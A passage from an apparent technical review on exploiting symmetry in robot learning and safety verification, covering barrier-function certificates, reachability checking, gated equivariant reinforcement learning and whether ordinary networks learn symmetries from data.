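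Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, use the result to show how much experience a symmetry saves. They merge each orbit into a single state, find a good policy for the smaller process and carry it back to the full one, where it is just as good. Their bound on the number of practice episodes grows with the number of states, actions and possible next states, and they divide it by the orbit sizes of all three. This reduction looks too large. Merging each corridor scene with its mirror image halves the number of scenes but leaves the number of actions per scene unchanged, because the robot still has to choose between left and right.

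These results concern reward, so they cover safety only to the extent that the reward captures it. Control engineers often prove safety separately, using a function that depends on the hazards and the dynamics but not on the task.

### What a barrier function certifies

Let x be the robot's state and h(x) its clearance, which is negative in states that violate the safety constraint. For a round pillar, h can be the distance to the pillar's centre minus its radius. A robot with positive clearance may still be unable to avoid a collision, for example if it cannot stop and is facing the pillar from ten centimetres away.

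A control barrier function b gives each state a number that accounts for this. Every state with b(x) ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint, and in each such state the robot has some permitted control for which

rate of change of b ≥ −α(b),

where α is zero at zero and increases with b. Take α(b) = 0.5b, with time in seconds. Then b may fall by 1 per second when it equals 2, by 0.1 per second when it equals 0.2, and not at all when it reaches zero. A robot that starts with b ≥ 0 and always uses such a control never leaves the safe set. A safety filter can therefore leave a learned policy alone and override it only when its chosen control would violate the inequality.

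Finding a barrier function is the hard part. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, calculate one by looking ahead. They assume that the designer knows a refuge, a set of states from which the robot can keep a minimum clearance for ever. For each starting state, they consider every path that reaches the refuge within a time T, and take the best of these paths:

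H(x) = the maximum, over permitted controls, of the minimum of h(x(t)) − ct for t between 0 and T.

The minimum is taken at the moment on a path when the safety margin is smallest, and ct is a small deduction that grows with time. If H(x) is positive, the robot has an escape. Computing each value of H(x) requires solving an optimisation problem, and a grid that covers a vehicle's positions and headings can have more than 100,000 points.

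### Three conditions for copying a certificate

Let D be a transformation of states, such as a rotation about the pillar. Wiltz and Dimarogonas prove that H(D(x)) = H(x) under three conditions:

1. The constraint is symmetric, so that h(D(x)) = h(x).
2. The dynamics are equivariant, so that a transformed control in a transformed state produces the transformed motion, and the transformation maps the set of permitted controls exactly onto itself.
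3. The refuge is symmetric, so that D maps it onto itself.

The proof transforms the best escape path from x. The second condition ensures that the robot can drive the transformed path from D(x) using permitted controls. The first ensures that this path has the same clearance as the original at every moment, and the third ensures that it ends in the refuge. So the robot has at least as good an escape from D(x) as from x. The same argument works in reverse, so the two values are equal.

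Wiltz and Dimarogonas apply this to a wheeled vehicle that steers like a bicycle. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and it controls its speed and steering angle. Near a round pillar, three other numbers describe the same state: the distance from the pillar's centre, the compass bearing from the centre, and the heading relative to the line from the centre. The bearing affects neither the clearance nor the way the state changes. H therefore does not depend on the bearing and needs to be calculated only along a single line outwards from the pillar. Reflection in that line swaps left and right steering, which halves the number of headings to calculate.

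The measured savings were large:

| System | Points calculated directly | All points | Time with symmetry | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed around a plane | 4,725 | 189,225 | 337 s | 2 h 50 min |
| Bicycle model, less agile | 903 | 152,561 | 182 s | 5 h 2 min |
| Bicycle model, more agile | 630 | 68,921 | 115 s | 2 h 34 min |
| Unicycle | 630 | 68,921 | 74 s | 1 h 38 min |

In theory, the copied values equal the directly calculated ones. For the less agile bicycle model, they differed by 0.003 on average and by 0.018 at most.

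### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Suppose there is a second pillar just north of the first. A robot coming from the south, aimed slightly to the left of the first pillar's centre, can pass it on the left. After a quarter turn about the first pillar, the robot comes from the west, again aimed slightly to the left of the centre. Passing on the left would now take it into the second pillar, and it may be too late to pass on the right. Clearance is now the distance to the nearer pillar, which rotation about the first pillar doesn't preserve. If the safety certificate were copied from the first approach to the second, it could therefore classify a state as safe when the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

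The designer can still use some symmetry, because two equal pillars look the same after a half turn about the midpoint between them and after reflection in either of two lines through that point. Wiltz and Dimarogonas also prove a local version of the theorem, whose conditions need to hold only within a region, as long as the best escape paths from the starting states never leave it. Their example is a vehicle that always moves forwards and starts at least two turning radii inside the region's edge.

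A robot that turns less sharply to the left than to the right breaks the second condition. For example, a point robot that cannot stop might have a minimum turning radius of 3 metres to the right and 6 metres to the left. A pillar with a radius of 1 metre has its centre 2.2 metres ahead and half a metre to the left. If the robot turns hard right, it clears the pillar by 13 centimetres. In the mirrored scene, the pillar's centre is half a metre to the right, so the robot needs to turn left. Its tightest left turn overlaps the pillar by 14 centimetres, and a hard right turn hits the pillar too. The robot starts equally far from the pillar in both scenes, but it cannot avoid a collision in the mirrored one. Rotating the whole scene does not swap left and right steering, so the designer can still copy certificates around the pillar and loses only the saving from reflection.

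An off-centre refuge breaks the third condition. Suppose the only refuge the designer has identified is a bay to the east of the pillar. A robot on the east side can drive straight there, while one on the west side has to go round the pillar and may have to pass close to it. The two states have different values of H, even though they differ only by a rotation. If the first two conditions hold everywhere, the robot can wait just as safely in any rotated copy of the bay, so the designer can fix the problem by using all the copies together as the refuge. But if the bay is safe only because of something local, such as a wall that keeps traffic out, the constraint is not symmetric and the rotated copies are not refuges.

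### Obstacles with no symmetry

Few obstacles are round, but a vehicle on a flat floor usually drives the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces. Wiltz and Dimarogonas also have a method that uses only this symmetry of the dynamics. If b is a barrier function for one constraint and the dynamics are equivariant, then moving b gives a barrier function for the moved constraint. This requires less than the second condition above, because the transformation only has to map permitted controls to permitted controls and doesn't have to reach all of them.

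For an elliptical pillar, the method goes as follows.

1. Replace the pillar with a straight wall that touches it, with the pillar entirely behind the wall. A robot that stays in front of the wall cannot hit the pillar. Calculate a barrier function for the wall, for positions along a single line at right angles to it.
2. Move the wall and this line around the pillar by shifts and rotations, so that the wall touches each point of the boundary in turn.
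3. Check that at each point on the moved line, a slightly different placement of the wall would not give a higher value. If one would, choose a different line or a different simplified constraint.
4. Give each state the highest value that any of the moved lines through it assigns.

Taking the highest value is valid because each placement of the wall fully guarantees safety by itself. The result can be conservative, since the robot may be safe in states that no placement of the wall certifies. The same approach works for any smooth convex obstacle. For a corner, the wall pivots about the corner point. Wiltz and Dimarogonas produced barrier functions for several convex and non-convex obstacles from one line of calculated values, although they note that finding a suitable line and simplified constraint can be difficult.

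An equivariant policy relies on symmetry in both the robot's motion and its surroundings. The barrier method relies only on symmetry in the motion and takes the obstacle's shape as a separate input. A designer can often test the motion's symmetry in an empty car park.

A certificate can also carry over between two systems that match only approximately, if the designer adds a margin. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) calculates a barrier function for a simple model and applies it to a more complicated machine. A "simulation function" bounds the mismatch between the two, and the margin allows for that mismatch. In numerical experiments, a quadrotor controlled this way avoided collisions in a cluttered three-dimensional space. Finding the simulation function is the main difficulty, and the paper leaves learning one from data to future work.

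*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calculates a safety margin for certificates that use a compressed description of the state, which may merge several real states into one. Suppose the true clearances of the merged states differ by at most 30 centimetres. A certificate that doesn't overstate the clearance of one of these states may still overstate the others by up to 30 centimetres. The filter must require that much extra clearance, plus an allowance for errors in the compressed model of the dynamics. The barrier inequality must also be checked again at the new, stricter boundary.

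*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) deals with coordinates that do not determine the state, even up to symmetry. It bounds the effect of the missing information and gives a test to check in advance whether any is missing. It also notes that several earlier studies did not verify their learned neural certificates, so the evidence that these certificates transfer is experimental.

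### Checking plans by reusing trajectories

Before this work on barrier functions, engineers used symmetry to speed up the checking of existing controllers. In such a check, a verification tool takes a set of starting states and calculates a region that contains every state the vehicle can ever reach from them, and possibly some it can't. If the region doesn't overlap any obstacle, the vehicle is safe.

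Transforming one of these regions is quicker than calculating a new one. Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* that if the dynamics are equivariant, the transformed region is valid for the transformed set of starting states. The vehicle's target has to be transformed as well. In their example, rotating an aircraft's starting position rotates its path only if the waypoint it is flying towards rotates too. Their tool, CacheReach, describes each leg of a flight in coordinates centred on its waypoint, then stores the regions it calculates and reuses them for later legs and other aircraft, which saved up to 66% of the computing time.

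In *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications*, Sibai and Mitra (2020) merge all symmetric legs of a plan into one representative leg. If shifts and rotations leave the dynamics unchanged, all straight legs of the same length can share a representative. The vehicle may drive this leg many times, starting from slightly different states each time. Once further repetitions add no new reachable states, the calculation covers routes of any length, including an endless loop around the same four waypoints.

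The obstacles, however, differ from leg to leg. *SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) places the obstacles from all the merged legs around the representative at once. If the reachable region misses all of them, every original leg is safe. If it touches one, the tool splits the group of legs in two and checks again, until it has proved the plan safe or every leg is in its own group. Asymmetric surroundings therefore slow the check, but they cannot make the tool wrongly declare a plan safe. If the tool can't prove safety, it reports "unknown", because the apparent collision may be real or may come from overestimating the reachable region.

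For a simulated car on a plan with 458 legs, one representative was enough, and the check took 4.3 minutes instead of 75. On a plan with 520 legs, the tool needed two splits and took 4.5 minutes. With more obstacles around the same plan, it needed ten splits and took 8.9 minutes, compared with 95 minutes for the same method without symmetry.

Using more symmetry did not always make the check faster. For a quadrotor steered by a neural network, using shifts alone sorted 520 legs into seven groups. None needed splitting, and the check took 5.3 minutes. Adding rotations put all the legs into one group, but the tool then split it six times, and the check took 8.1 minutes.

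All these guarantees assume that the dynamics have the symmetry the user specifies. Sibai and colleagues say that SceneChecker doesn't check this, and that real vehicles may not be exactly symmetric. SceneChecker could report that a vehicle with a worn wheel is safe when the result holds only for a model of the undamaged vehicle. The controller has to be symmetric too, and Sibai and colleagues had to modify the quadrotor's neural network to make it respect rotations.

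### When symmetry fails in a few places

SceneChecker allows for every obstacle in a group of legs, whereas a learning system with a built-in symmetry averages over the situations that the symmetry treats as equivalent. Chang and colleagues model this by comparing the true decision process with a symmetric one, in which the reward and transition probabilities for each state-action pair are averages over all its transformed copies.

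Suppose a robot moves on a square grid with fourfold rotational symmetry, so each move has four rotated copies, and an obstacle blocks one copy of a particular move. In the averaged process, each copy succeeds 75% of the time. The robot's estimated chance of success is therefore too high for the blocked copy and too low for the three open ones.

Two numbers measure the mismatch at each state and action. The reward mismatch ε_R is the difference between the true and averaged rewards. The transition mismatch ε_P is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of next states. In the grid example, ε_P is 0.25 for each open move and 0.75 for the blocked one. If the discount factor is γ and no reward exceeds R_max in size, no value can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). The error from planning one step ahead with the averaged process is then at most

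δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P.

The first term is the error in the immediate reward. The second is the error in predicting where the action leads, multiplied by the largest possible difference in later reward.

An error in one place also affects the values of the states that lead to it, and then the states that lead to those. Let δ_max be the largest one-step error anywhere, and G the largest difference between the optimal values in the true and averaged processes. One step of planning adds at most δ_max and carries over the existing difference, reduced by the discount. So G ≤ δ_max + γG, which gives

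G ≤ δ_max/(1 − γ).

For example, take γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, so that all values lie between −100 and 100 and no two can differ by more than 200. If the symmetry fails only in the reward, by at most 0.1, the values differ by at most 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is a useful guarantee. If it fails only in the transitions, by at most 0.05, then δ_max = 2 × 0.99 × 100 × 0.05 = 9.9 and the bound is 990, which is too large to be informative. For the bound to fall below 200, the transition mismatch must be below about 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.05 gives a bound of 9, when the largest possible difference is 20. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the robot plans further ahead.

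A single obstacle causes a much larger mismatch than 0.05. The blocked move above gives a bound of 14,850 with the same discount of 0.99, which Chang and colleagues used in their grid world. Their robot receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, so the true optimal values lie between −1 and 1. The bound is too loose to rule out great harm from the symmetry, but it doesn't show that such harm occurs. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) proves a similar bound for networks that link vehicles to roadside equipment, where uneven road layouts break the symmetry. It likewise relies on experiments to find the actual effect.

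To see how errors spread, Chang and colleagues rotated the goal in a small grid by a quarter turn and left the obstacles in place. They then compared the optimal value of each state with that of its rotated copy. A learner with the symmetry built in has to treat the two values as equal, but the differences were large around the obstacles and extended into the surrounding cells. As a result, the learner chose some wrong moves.

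### A gate that switches the symmetry off

Chang and colleagues propose using the symmetry only where it holds. They train two networks to predict what happens after each action, one with the symmetry built in and one without. Only the unconstrained network can learn the right prediction where the symmetry fails, so the two predictions should differ there, whereas both networks can learn it where the symmetry holds. The method flags the state-action pairs with the largest disagreements, and a third network, the gate, learns to recognise them. The robot uses an unconstrained estimate of value for flagged pairs and a symmetric one elsewhere. For choosing actions, a second gate is trained to switch the symmetry off for the whole state if any available action seems to break it.

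Let λ(s, a) be 1 where the gate switches the symmetry off and 0 where it leaves it on. The difference in optimal values is then at most

the maximum of (1 − λ(s, a)) δ(s, a), divided by 1 − γ.

If the gate catches every pair where the symmetry fails, the bound is zero. But because the bound depends on the maximum, catching 99 of 100 equally bad pairs doesn't improve it. A false alarm is less serious, because the robot only loses the symmetry's data savings in that place. Where mistakes are dangerous, this is a reason to set the gate to err towards switching the symmetry off.

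In the grid world, the robot had to reach a goal on a 15-by-15 board, and its state recorded only its own position and the goal's. With no obstacles, the gated learner kept using the symmetry and performed as well as the fully symmetric one. As Chang and colleagues added obstacles, the fully symmetric learner's performance fell fastest. Two earlier methods, which relax the symmetry everywhere by some amount, were only slightly better than an ordinary learner. The gated learner did best at every number of obstacles, and its lead grew with the number.

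The gated learner also did best when half the obstacles became passable but carried a penalty, so that those obstacles broke the symmetry only through the reward. In a third version, with 40 obstacles, each move went in an unintended direction 35% of the time. The gated learner still did best, though the fully symmetric learner recovered to a reasonable level because the random slips sometimes carried the robot round an obstacle and partly hid the asymmetry.

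The clearest result in continuous control came from a simulated UR5e, an industrial robot arm that had to move its tip to a given position and orientation. Rotating the target should rotate the required movement, but joint limits and contact with the floor break this symmetry. The fully symmetric learner and one of the partly symmetric ones became unstable or failed, while the gated learner remained stable and earned the highest reward. On a simpler arm task that fixed the tip's orientation, the gated and fully symmetric learners performed about equally.

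The gated learner had mixed results on simulated walking and swimming. It was clearly best on a four-legged robot. On a one-legged hopper, it learned fastest, but an ordinary learner ended slightly ahead. On a swimmer whose symmetry was nearly exact, the fully symmetric learner finished ahead, so the gate slightly reduced performance where there was little for it to correct.

The method needs extra networks and longer training. If the symmetry fails almost everywhere, which gravity can cause, the gate switches it off almost everywhere and the robot learns much as it would without the symmetry. The designer also has to estimate roughly how common the failures are to decide how large a disagreement counts as one. The four-legged robot did better when the method flagged only the most extreme disagreements. The simpler arm did better when the method flagged many more, and flagging only the most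 extreme ones made the arm's performance decline late in training. All the experiments gave the robot numerical states, and learning from camera images remains future work.

A more basic limit for safety is that the gate learns from what has already happened to the robot. Recall the corridor with an unguarded stairwell on the left, in a building where the robot has only steered right. The symmetric predictor forecasts that the floor continues on the left. The unconstrained predictor has no data from there, so whether its forecast differs depends on how it extrapolates. The gate can learn about the stairwell reliably only after the robot has driven into it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in the building. The experiments also measured total reward and did not count collisions. A barrier function can keep the robot away from the stairwell on its first visit, but only if someone has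 included the stairwell in the constraint.

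## Do ordinary networks learn symmetries well enough to rely on them?

Most deployed networks have few symmetries built in. A convolutional network handles shifts of an image well, but its design doesn't ensure that it will mirror its steering in a mirrored corridor. It has to learn that symmetry from examples, which usually show some objects from every side and others from only a few. The network may fail to apply the symmetry to the objects it has seen from only a few sides, even if the symmetry holds for them.

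### One missing rotation

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) set up a simple version of this problem using images of handwritten digits, each rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. The training data included nine of the ten digits at all eight angles and the tenth, say the 5, at every angle except upright. If a network had learned from the other digits that rotation doesn't change what a digit is, it should recognise an upright 5.

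They trained three common kinds of network: a plain multi-layer network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Accuracy closely followed training accuracy on an ordinary random test set but was considerably lower on the held-back upright digits for all three. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Training on more angles did, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

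The test is slightly unfair for the digits 6 and 9, but the results are averages over all ten choices of the held-back digit. Their dependence on the number of angles needs an explanation in any case.

### The kernel argument

Perin and Deny's explanation uses kernels. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with the weights chosen so that its predictions match the training labels exactly. By a known theorem, training a network by gradient descent (under a standard scaling of the weights) becomes equivalent to kernel regression as the network's layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the architecture fixes the kernel, and training does not change it.

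Now take two digits, A and B, each at N rotations. Label the images of A +1 and those of B −1, and arrange all 2N around a circle so that the labels alternate. Rotating two images by the same angle leaves their similarity unchanged, so similarity depends only on how far apart two images are on the circle. (This is exact within each digit's orbit. Between two real digits it is only roughly true, and Perin and Deny average the similarities to make it so.)

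We can split a table K of similarities with this pattern into waves around the circle, from a constant wave to one that changes sign at every step. Each wave has a strength λ, which is large if the kernel can easily produce predictions of that shape. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 are the fastest wave.

Remove one image and predict its label from the rest. A standard identity gives the error as the image's entry in K⁻¹y, where y is the list of labels, divided by its diagonal entry in K⁻¹. Because y is the fastest wave, K⁻¹ simply divides it by λ_fast. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the average of 1/λ over all the waves. So the size of the error is

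error = (1/λ_fast) / (average of 1/λ).

An error of 0 is a perfect prediction. The classification is correct when the error is below 1, because the prediction still has the right sign, and wrong when the error is above 1.

The smallest case has four images, A and B each upright and upside down. Let s be the similarity between the two images of one digit, d the similarity between images of different digits, and 1 the similarity of an image to itself. The strengths are then 1 + 2d + s, 1 − s (twice) and, for the fastest wave, 1 − 2d + s. If the upright A is missing, its predicted score, which should be +1, is:

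| Similarity between digits, d | Similarity within a digit, s | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +1 |

In the first row, the upright A looks more like either image of B than like its own upside-down copy, and the prediction is wrong. Moving the digits apart makes the prediction barely correct. Making the two images of A more alike, as happens between neighbouring images when an orbit has more angles, improves it further. These changes correspond to Perin and Deny's two conditions for success, which are that the classes must be far apart and their orbits must be densely sampled.

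B kept its label when it was turned upside down, and the network needed to learn that A does too. Nothing in the calculation carries this over from B to A. The images of B affect the prediction only by pulling it towards −1.

The last row, where s = 1, describes a network with the symmetry built in. Its kernel treats the two images of A as identical, so what the network learns about one applies to the other. Perin and Deny confirmed this with shifted digits. A convolutional network that averages over all positions in its last layer had zero error on a missing shift, to machine precision. Without that averaging, the network did not generalise well, because convolution alone doesn't make the final output invariant.

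Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that nobody built in. This follows mathematically for infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel, but the support for real networks is experimental. With 13 examples of each of the ten digits, the theory's predicted accuracy and a trained network's accuracy rose similarly with the number of angles, and neither showed a sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the rule. The theory was less accurate for convolutional networks that average over positions, which made surprisingly small errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this. Real networks also change their internal features during training, which a fixed kernel leaves out, and Perin and Deny accept that some may learn symmetries that way.

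### Earlier evidence from rare classes

Researchers had seen the same failure before there was a theory of it. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used images of 49 handwritten Japanese characters and gave each image one random rotation. They then made the class sizes very unequal, with 4,828 of the 7,864 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest.

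They measured invariance by comparing the probabilities that a network assigned to the possible characters before and after a further rotation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The networks were close to invariant on the large classes and much less so on the small ones. The same happened with changes in background brightness and stroke thickness. Showing the rare characters more often reduced the gap but left much of it, since repeating five images adds no new rotations. In a further test, every class had the same number of original images and only the number of transformed versions differed. The networks were still less invariant on classes with fewer transformed versions, so the variety of transformations was largely responsible.

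To remedy this, they trained a second network to imitate the transformations found in the data, without telling it which class an image belonged to, and then used it to produce new variants of the rare classes. This improved invariance and accuracy on those classes. They used this method for brightness and stroke thickness but not for rotation, and they knew of no such network that had learned rotation. Their networks, like those Perin and Deny studied, are small by present standards, while the case for learned symmetry rests mainly on larger models with more varied data.

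### What full augmentation achieves

The case for relying on ordinary networks to learn a symmetry is strong when the designer knows the symmetry and can apply it to every example. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) trained models without built-in rotation symmetry on randomly rotated molecules. The models had three tasks: predicting the forces on atoms, generating protein structures and cleaning up noisy three-dimensional images of molecules.

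To compute their measure, they rotate a molecule, run the model, and rotate the prediction back, then repeat this with other rotations. A perfectly equivariant model gives the same result every time. For any other model, the average of the results is the prediction of an equivariant model, and the spread around that average is due to the missing symmetry. Suppose the true value is 10 and two rotations give 11 and 13. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average prediction, 12, has a squared error of 4, and the spread contributes the remaining 1, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 20% of this model's loss.

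In Shen and colleagues' models, the share of the loss due to imperfect symmetry fell to about 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. This held for models with 1 million to 400 million adjustable weights. In the force task, the share fell to 0.1% and then rose slightly. Learning the symmetry was a much easier optimisation problem than learning the chemistry. But after a million steps, imperfect symmetry still accounted for about 6% of the protein model's loss at one stage of the generation process, and force models trained on 5,000 molecules or fewer became less equivariant as training went on.

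These results are consistent with Perin and Deny's. Random rotation covers every orientation for every kind of molecule in the training set, so the model doesn't have to infer missing orientations for any class. In the kernel argument's terms, the orbits are densely sampled.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, come closer to a real test of extension. They trained a small transformer to recognise objects such as furniture from sets of points in space. The training data included only small shifts, rotations and changes of size, and the test data included larger ones. The transformer's invariance extended to these larger changes. For rotations, it was nearly as accurate as PointNet, an architecture with special modules that can learn to realign a shape.

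The trained transformers compared points by multiplying their coordinates together in learned combinations. The simplest such combination, the dot product, doesn't change when both points rotate together about the origin. The transformers therefore had little left to learn about rotation, and their pattern of comparisons barely changed when the whole shape turned. To handle shifts, the network often concentrated on a single landmark point and appeared to subtract its position from the others. The resulting relative positions stay the same when the whole shape shifts.

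So the architecture was already close to having these symmetries. The transformer had more trouble learning symmetries that its architecture was not close to having. It did worse on combinations of shifts and rotations, and worse still on transformations that distort angles, even after many augmented examples. The experiment shows that a learned symmetry can extend to larger transformations, but it does not test whether the symmetry extends from one class to another, because every class received the same augmentation.

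### Built-in against learned symmetry at scale

Many researchers expect this difference to fade as models grow. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, reports that practitioners have repeatedly relaxed or dropped built-in symmetry, particularly for molecules. Equivariant networks can be hard to train at scale, and Shen and colleagues cite reports that these networks run 10 to 100 times more slowly. A model that is slightly asymmetric but much faster may reach a lower error for the same money.

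Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) give the most detailed evidence against that expectation in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four architectures to predict the energies and forces of molecules, using up to 34 million examples, and measured how quickly the loss fell as training compute grew. The loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to a negative power, which was −0.14 for the network with no rotation symmetry, −0.40 for the one with the richest equivariant features, and in between for the other two. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 28% for the first network and 60% for the second, and the gap widens with scale.

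Augmentation didn't close the gap. In training runs of 100 passes over 1% of the data, it prevented overfitting and restored the unconstrained network's usual exponent, but didn't raise it any further. A consistency penalty on rotated copies also left the exponent unchanged, and it required six times as much compute per step.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite a contrary result by Brehmer and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks with augmentation can match equivariant ones given enough compute. The two studies used different tasks, so neither result settles the question for the other's task. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor, and their four architectures differ in more than symmetry. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

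These results seem to conflict with Shen and colleagues'. If imperfect symmetry causes well under 1% of a force model's loss, perfecting the symmetry should hardly matter, yet the equivariant architectures performed far better. The most likely explanation is that most of their advantage comes from something else the architecture does, such as representing directions in a form that makes the chemistry easier to learn. Lawrence and colleagues found that equivariant methods help on molecular datasets whose molecules already sit in nearly standard orientations, and they similarly suggest a benefit specific to the domain that nobody has yet explained. A designer who wants reliable symmetry should not judge it by accuracy alone, since an equivariant model can be more accurate for other reasons.

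For systems that act, a small asymmetry may also matter more than its share of the loss suggests. When the models in Wang's simulations controlled an object, the one trained with full augmentation still did about 7% worse at new orientations than at familiar ones, while the equivariant one did equally well at both. A network without augmentation also drifted further from symmetry with each step it predicted ahead. Wang ran these tests on small models, so they provide little evidence about how the drift changes with model size.

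### Measuring a learned symmetry

The simplest measures, used by Zhou and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, compare outputs. But equal outputs can come from very different computations. Moskalev and colleagues compared saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. They rotated an image, computed its map, rotated the map back and measured its similarity to the original image's map. A network with built-in symmetry scored 1.00. One trained with augmentation scored 0.17, although its accuracy was almost the same. It had learned separate features for each orientation, and these happened to lead to the same answer.

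They then gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing to test what happens as the inputs change. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even with a slight blend, but built-in invariance did not.

Hidden layers are harder to check, because nobody specifies how their features should change when the input rotates. A measure that assumes a rule for this change can be badly wrong. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) applied one such measure to four networks. It ranked a provably equivariant network as the least equivariant and an untrained one as the most, because the untrained network's output hardly changed with its input.

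Their alternative compares which examples a layer treats as similar before and after rotation. If the layer is equivariant, and rotation acts on its features without stretching them, the two patterns of similarity match exactly and the score is 1. The equivariant network scored 1, the augmented one 0.991, one trained without augmentation 0.958 and the untrained one 0.540. The test can rule out exact equivariance but cannot establish it, since, for example, damage to the image from resizing barely affected the score. *SEIS* (2026), which introduces another measure of hidden layers, also found that augmentation increased equivariance, though Schlesinger and colleagues show that the SEIS measure misses the symmetry when rotation mixes a layer's channels.

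### Rare hazards and familiar tests

All these scores are averages over a chosen set of test inputs. Unless shared weights guarantee the symmetry, a good score on familiar inputs is no evidence that the symmetry holds on unfamiliar ones. Perin and Deny's networks passed the ordinary test but failed on the missing pose, and Lawrence and colleagues give the same warning based on their own experiments.

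The inputs that matter most for safety are often rare. Suppose the delivery robot has an ordinary network and has passed thousands of crates on both sides of the corridor. It has also encountered a wet-floor sign 20 times, always on the left, and learned to slow down. Mirror symmetry is correct for both objects. But the sign has few training examples, like Zhou and colleagues' rare characters, so the robot may not slow down the first time the sign appears on the right. These experiments tested digits and characters, not hazards, but the mechanism does not depend on what the images show. Similar questions apply to language models, such as whether a habit trained at one position in a prompt holds at another.

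An overall symmetry score would probably hide the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' training set, the largest class made up 61% of the images and the smallest 0.06%, so an average over such data would mostly reflect the largest class. The designer has to measure the symmetry separately for each hazard, at positions held back from training.

Pretraining on other data may help if it teaches the network the right invariances. In tests on artificial images, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that the invariances a network had learned affected its performance on a new task far more than the number of training examples or the choice of architecture. So it is important to know which invariances a pretrained network has, and on what kinds of input they hold.

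If the designer knows that the symmetry is correct, the robot can also check for disagreement while it is in use. It can compute one speed for the scene with the sign on the right and another for its mirror image, and take the slower speed if they differ.

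## How can situations that look alike differ in ways that matter for safety?

Comparing a scene with its mirror image, as the robot does with the wet-floor sign, helps only if both scenes call for the same behaviour. If they don't, the robot has to tell them apart. It may fail because its sensors don't record the difference, its architecture removes it, or training has taught the network to ignore it. A system may also apply a rule of equal treatment where the difference matters, or respond to the wording of a request and miss its meaning.

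### The input leaves the difference out

Let o be everything the robot observes in a state s, and let π(a | o) be the probability that its policy chooses action a after observing o. If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation o, then

probability of a in s₁ = π(a | o) = probability of a in s₂, for every action a.

Training can change π, but it cannot make π depend on something that is missing from o. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities are still the same in both states. States that share an observation form an equivalence class, so the earlier error floor applies to these classes as it does to orbits. This happened in Chang and colleagues' grid world, where the robot's state left out the obstacles.

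Memory can help a robot distinguish situations that look the same now if its earlier observations or actions differed. A robot that remembers passing a "stairs ahead" notice a minute ago can act differently from one that didn't pass it, even if both now see the same corridor. But if every observation and action so far has been the same in two situations, the policy gives each possible next action the same probability in both.

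Designers sometimes remove the information that distinguishes two situations. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, discuss a digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before its network receives the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. Most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding hardly affects accuracy, and it protects the classifier against small changes in pixel values. But it also deletes faint strokes. If somebody turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a value of 0.4, a person sees a 4, but the network receives the same input as it did for the 1.

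Only new information can solve this problem, and it may be worth getting. Suppose that in 2% of buildings the left side of the corridor ends at an unguarded stairwell, and the camera image is the same either way. Suppose also that a fall counts as a loss of 1,000, stopping to call for help as 5, and checking the floor with an extra sensor as 1. The average loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 if the robot drives on, 5 if it always stops, and 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.1 if it checks first and stops only when there is a stairwell. The robot still treats the two corridors alike until it checks, but checking is safe in both. This works only if the designer thought of stairwells and fitted the sensor.

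### The architecture erases the difference

A molecule is chiral if no rotation can make it match its mirror image, just as a left hand can't be rotated to match a right hand. The two mirror forms, called enantiomers, have the same atoms, bonds and distances between atoms.

Suppose an atom sits at the origin, with three different neighbours A, B and C at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Reflection across the plane x = 0 moves only A, to (−1, 0, 0). Each neighbour is still 1 unit from the centre and √2 from the others, and the bonds still meet at 90 degrees. But the signed volume A·(B × C) changes from +1 to −1, and no rotation can change it back. A network that uses only distances and angles therefore computes the same output for both forms, even though they can be told apart from the original coordinates.

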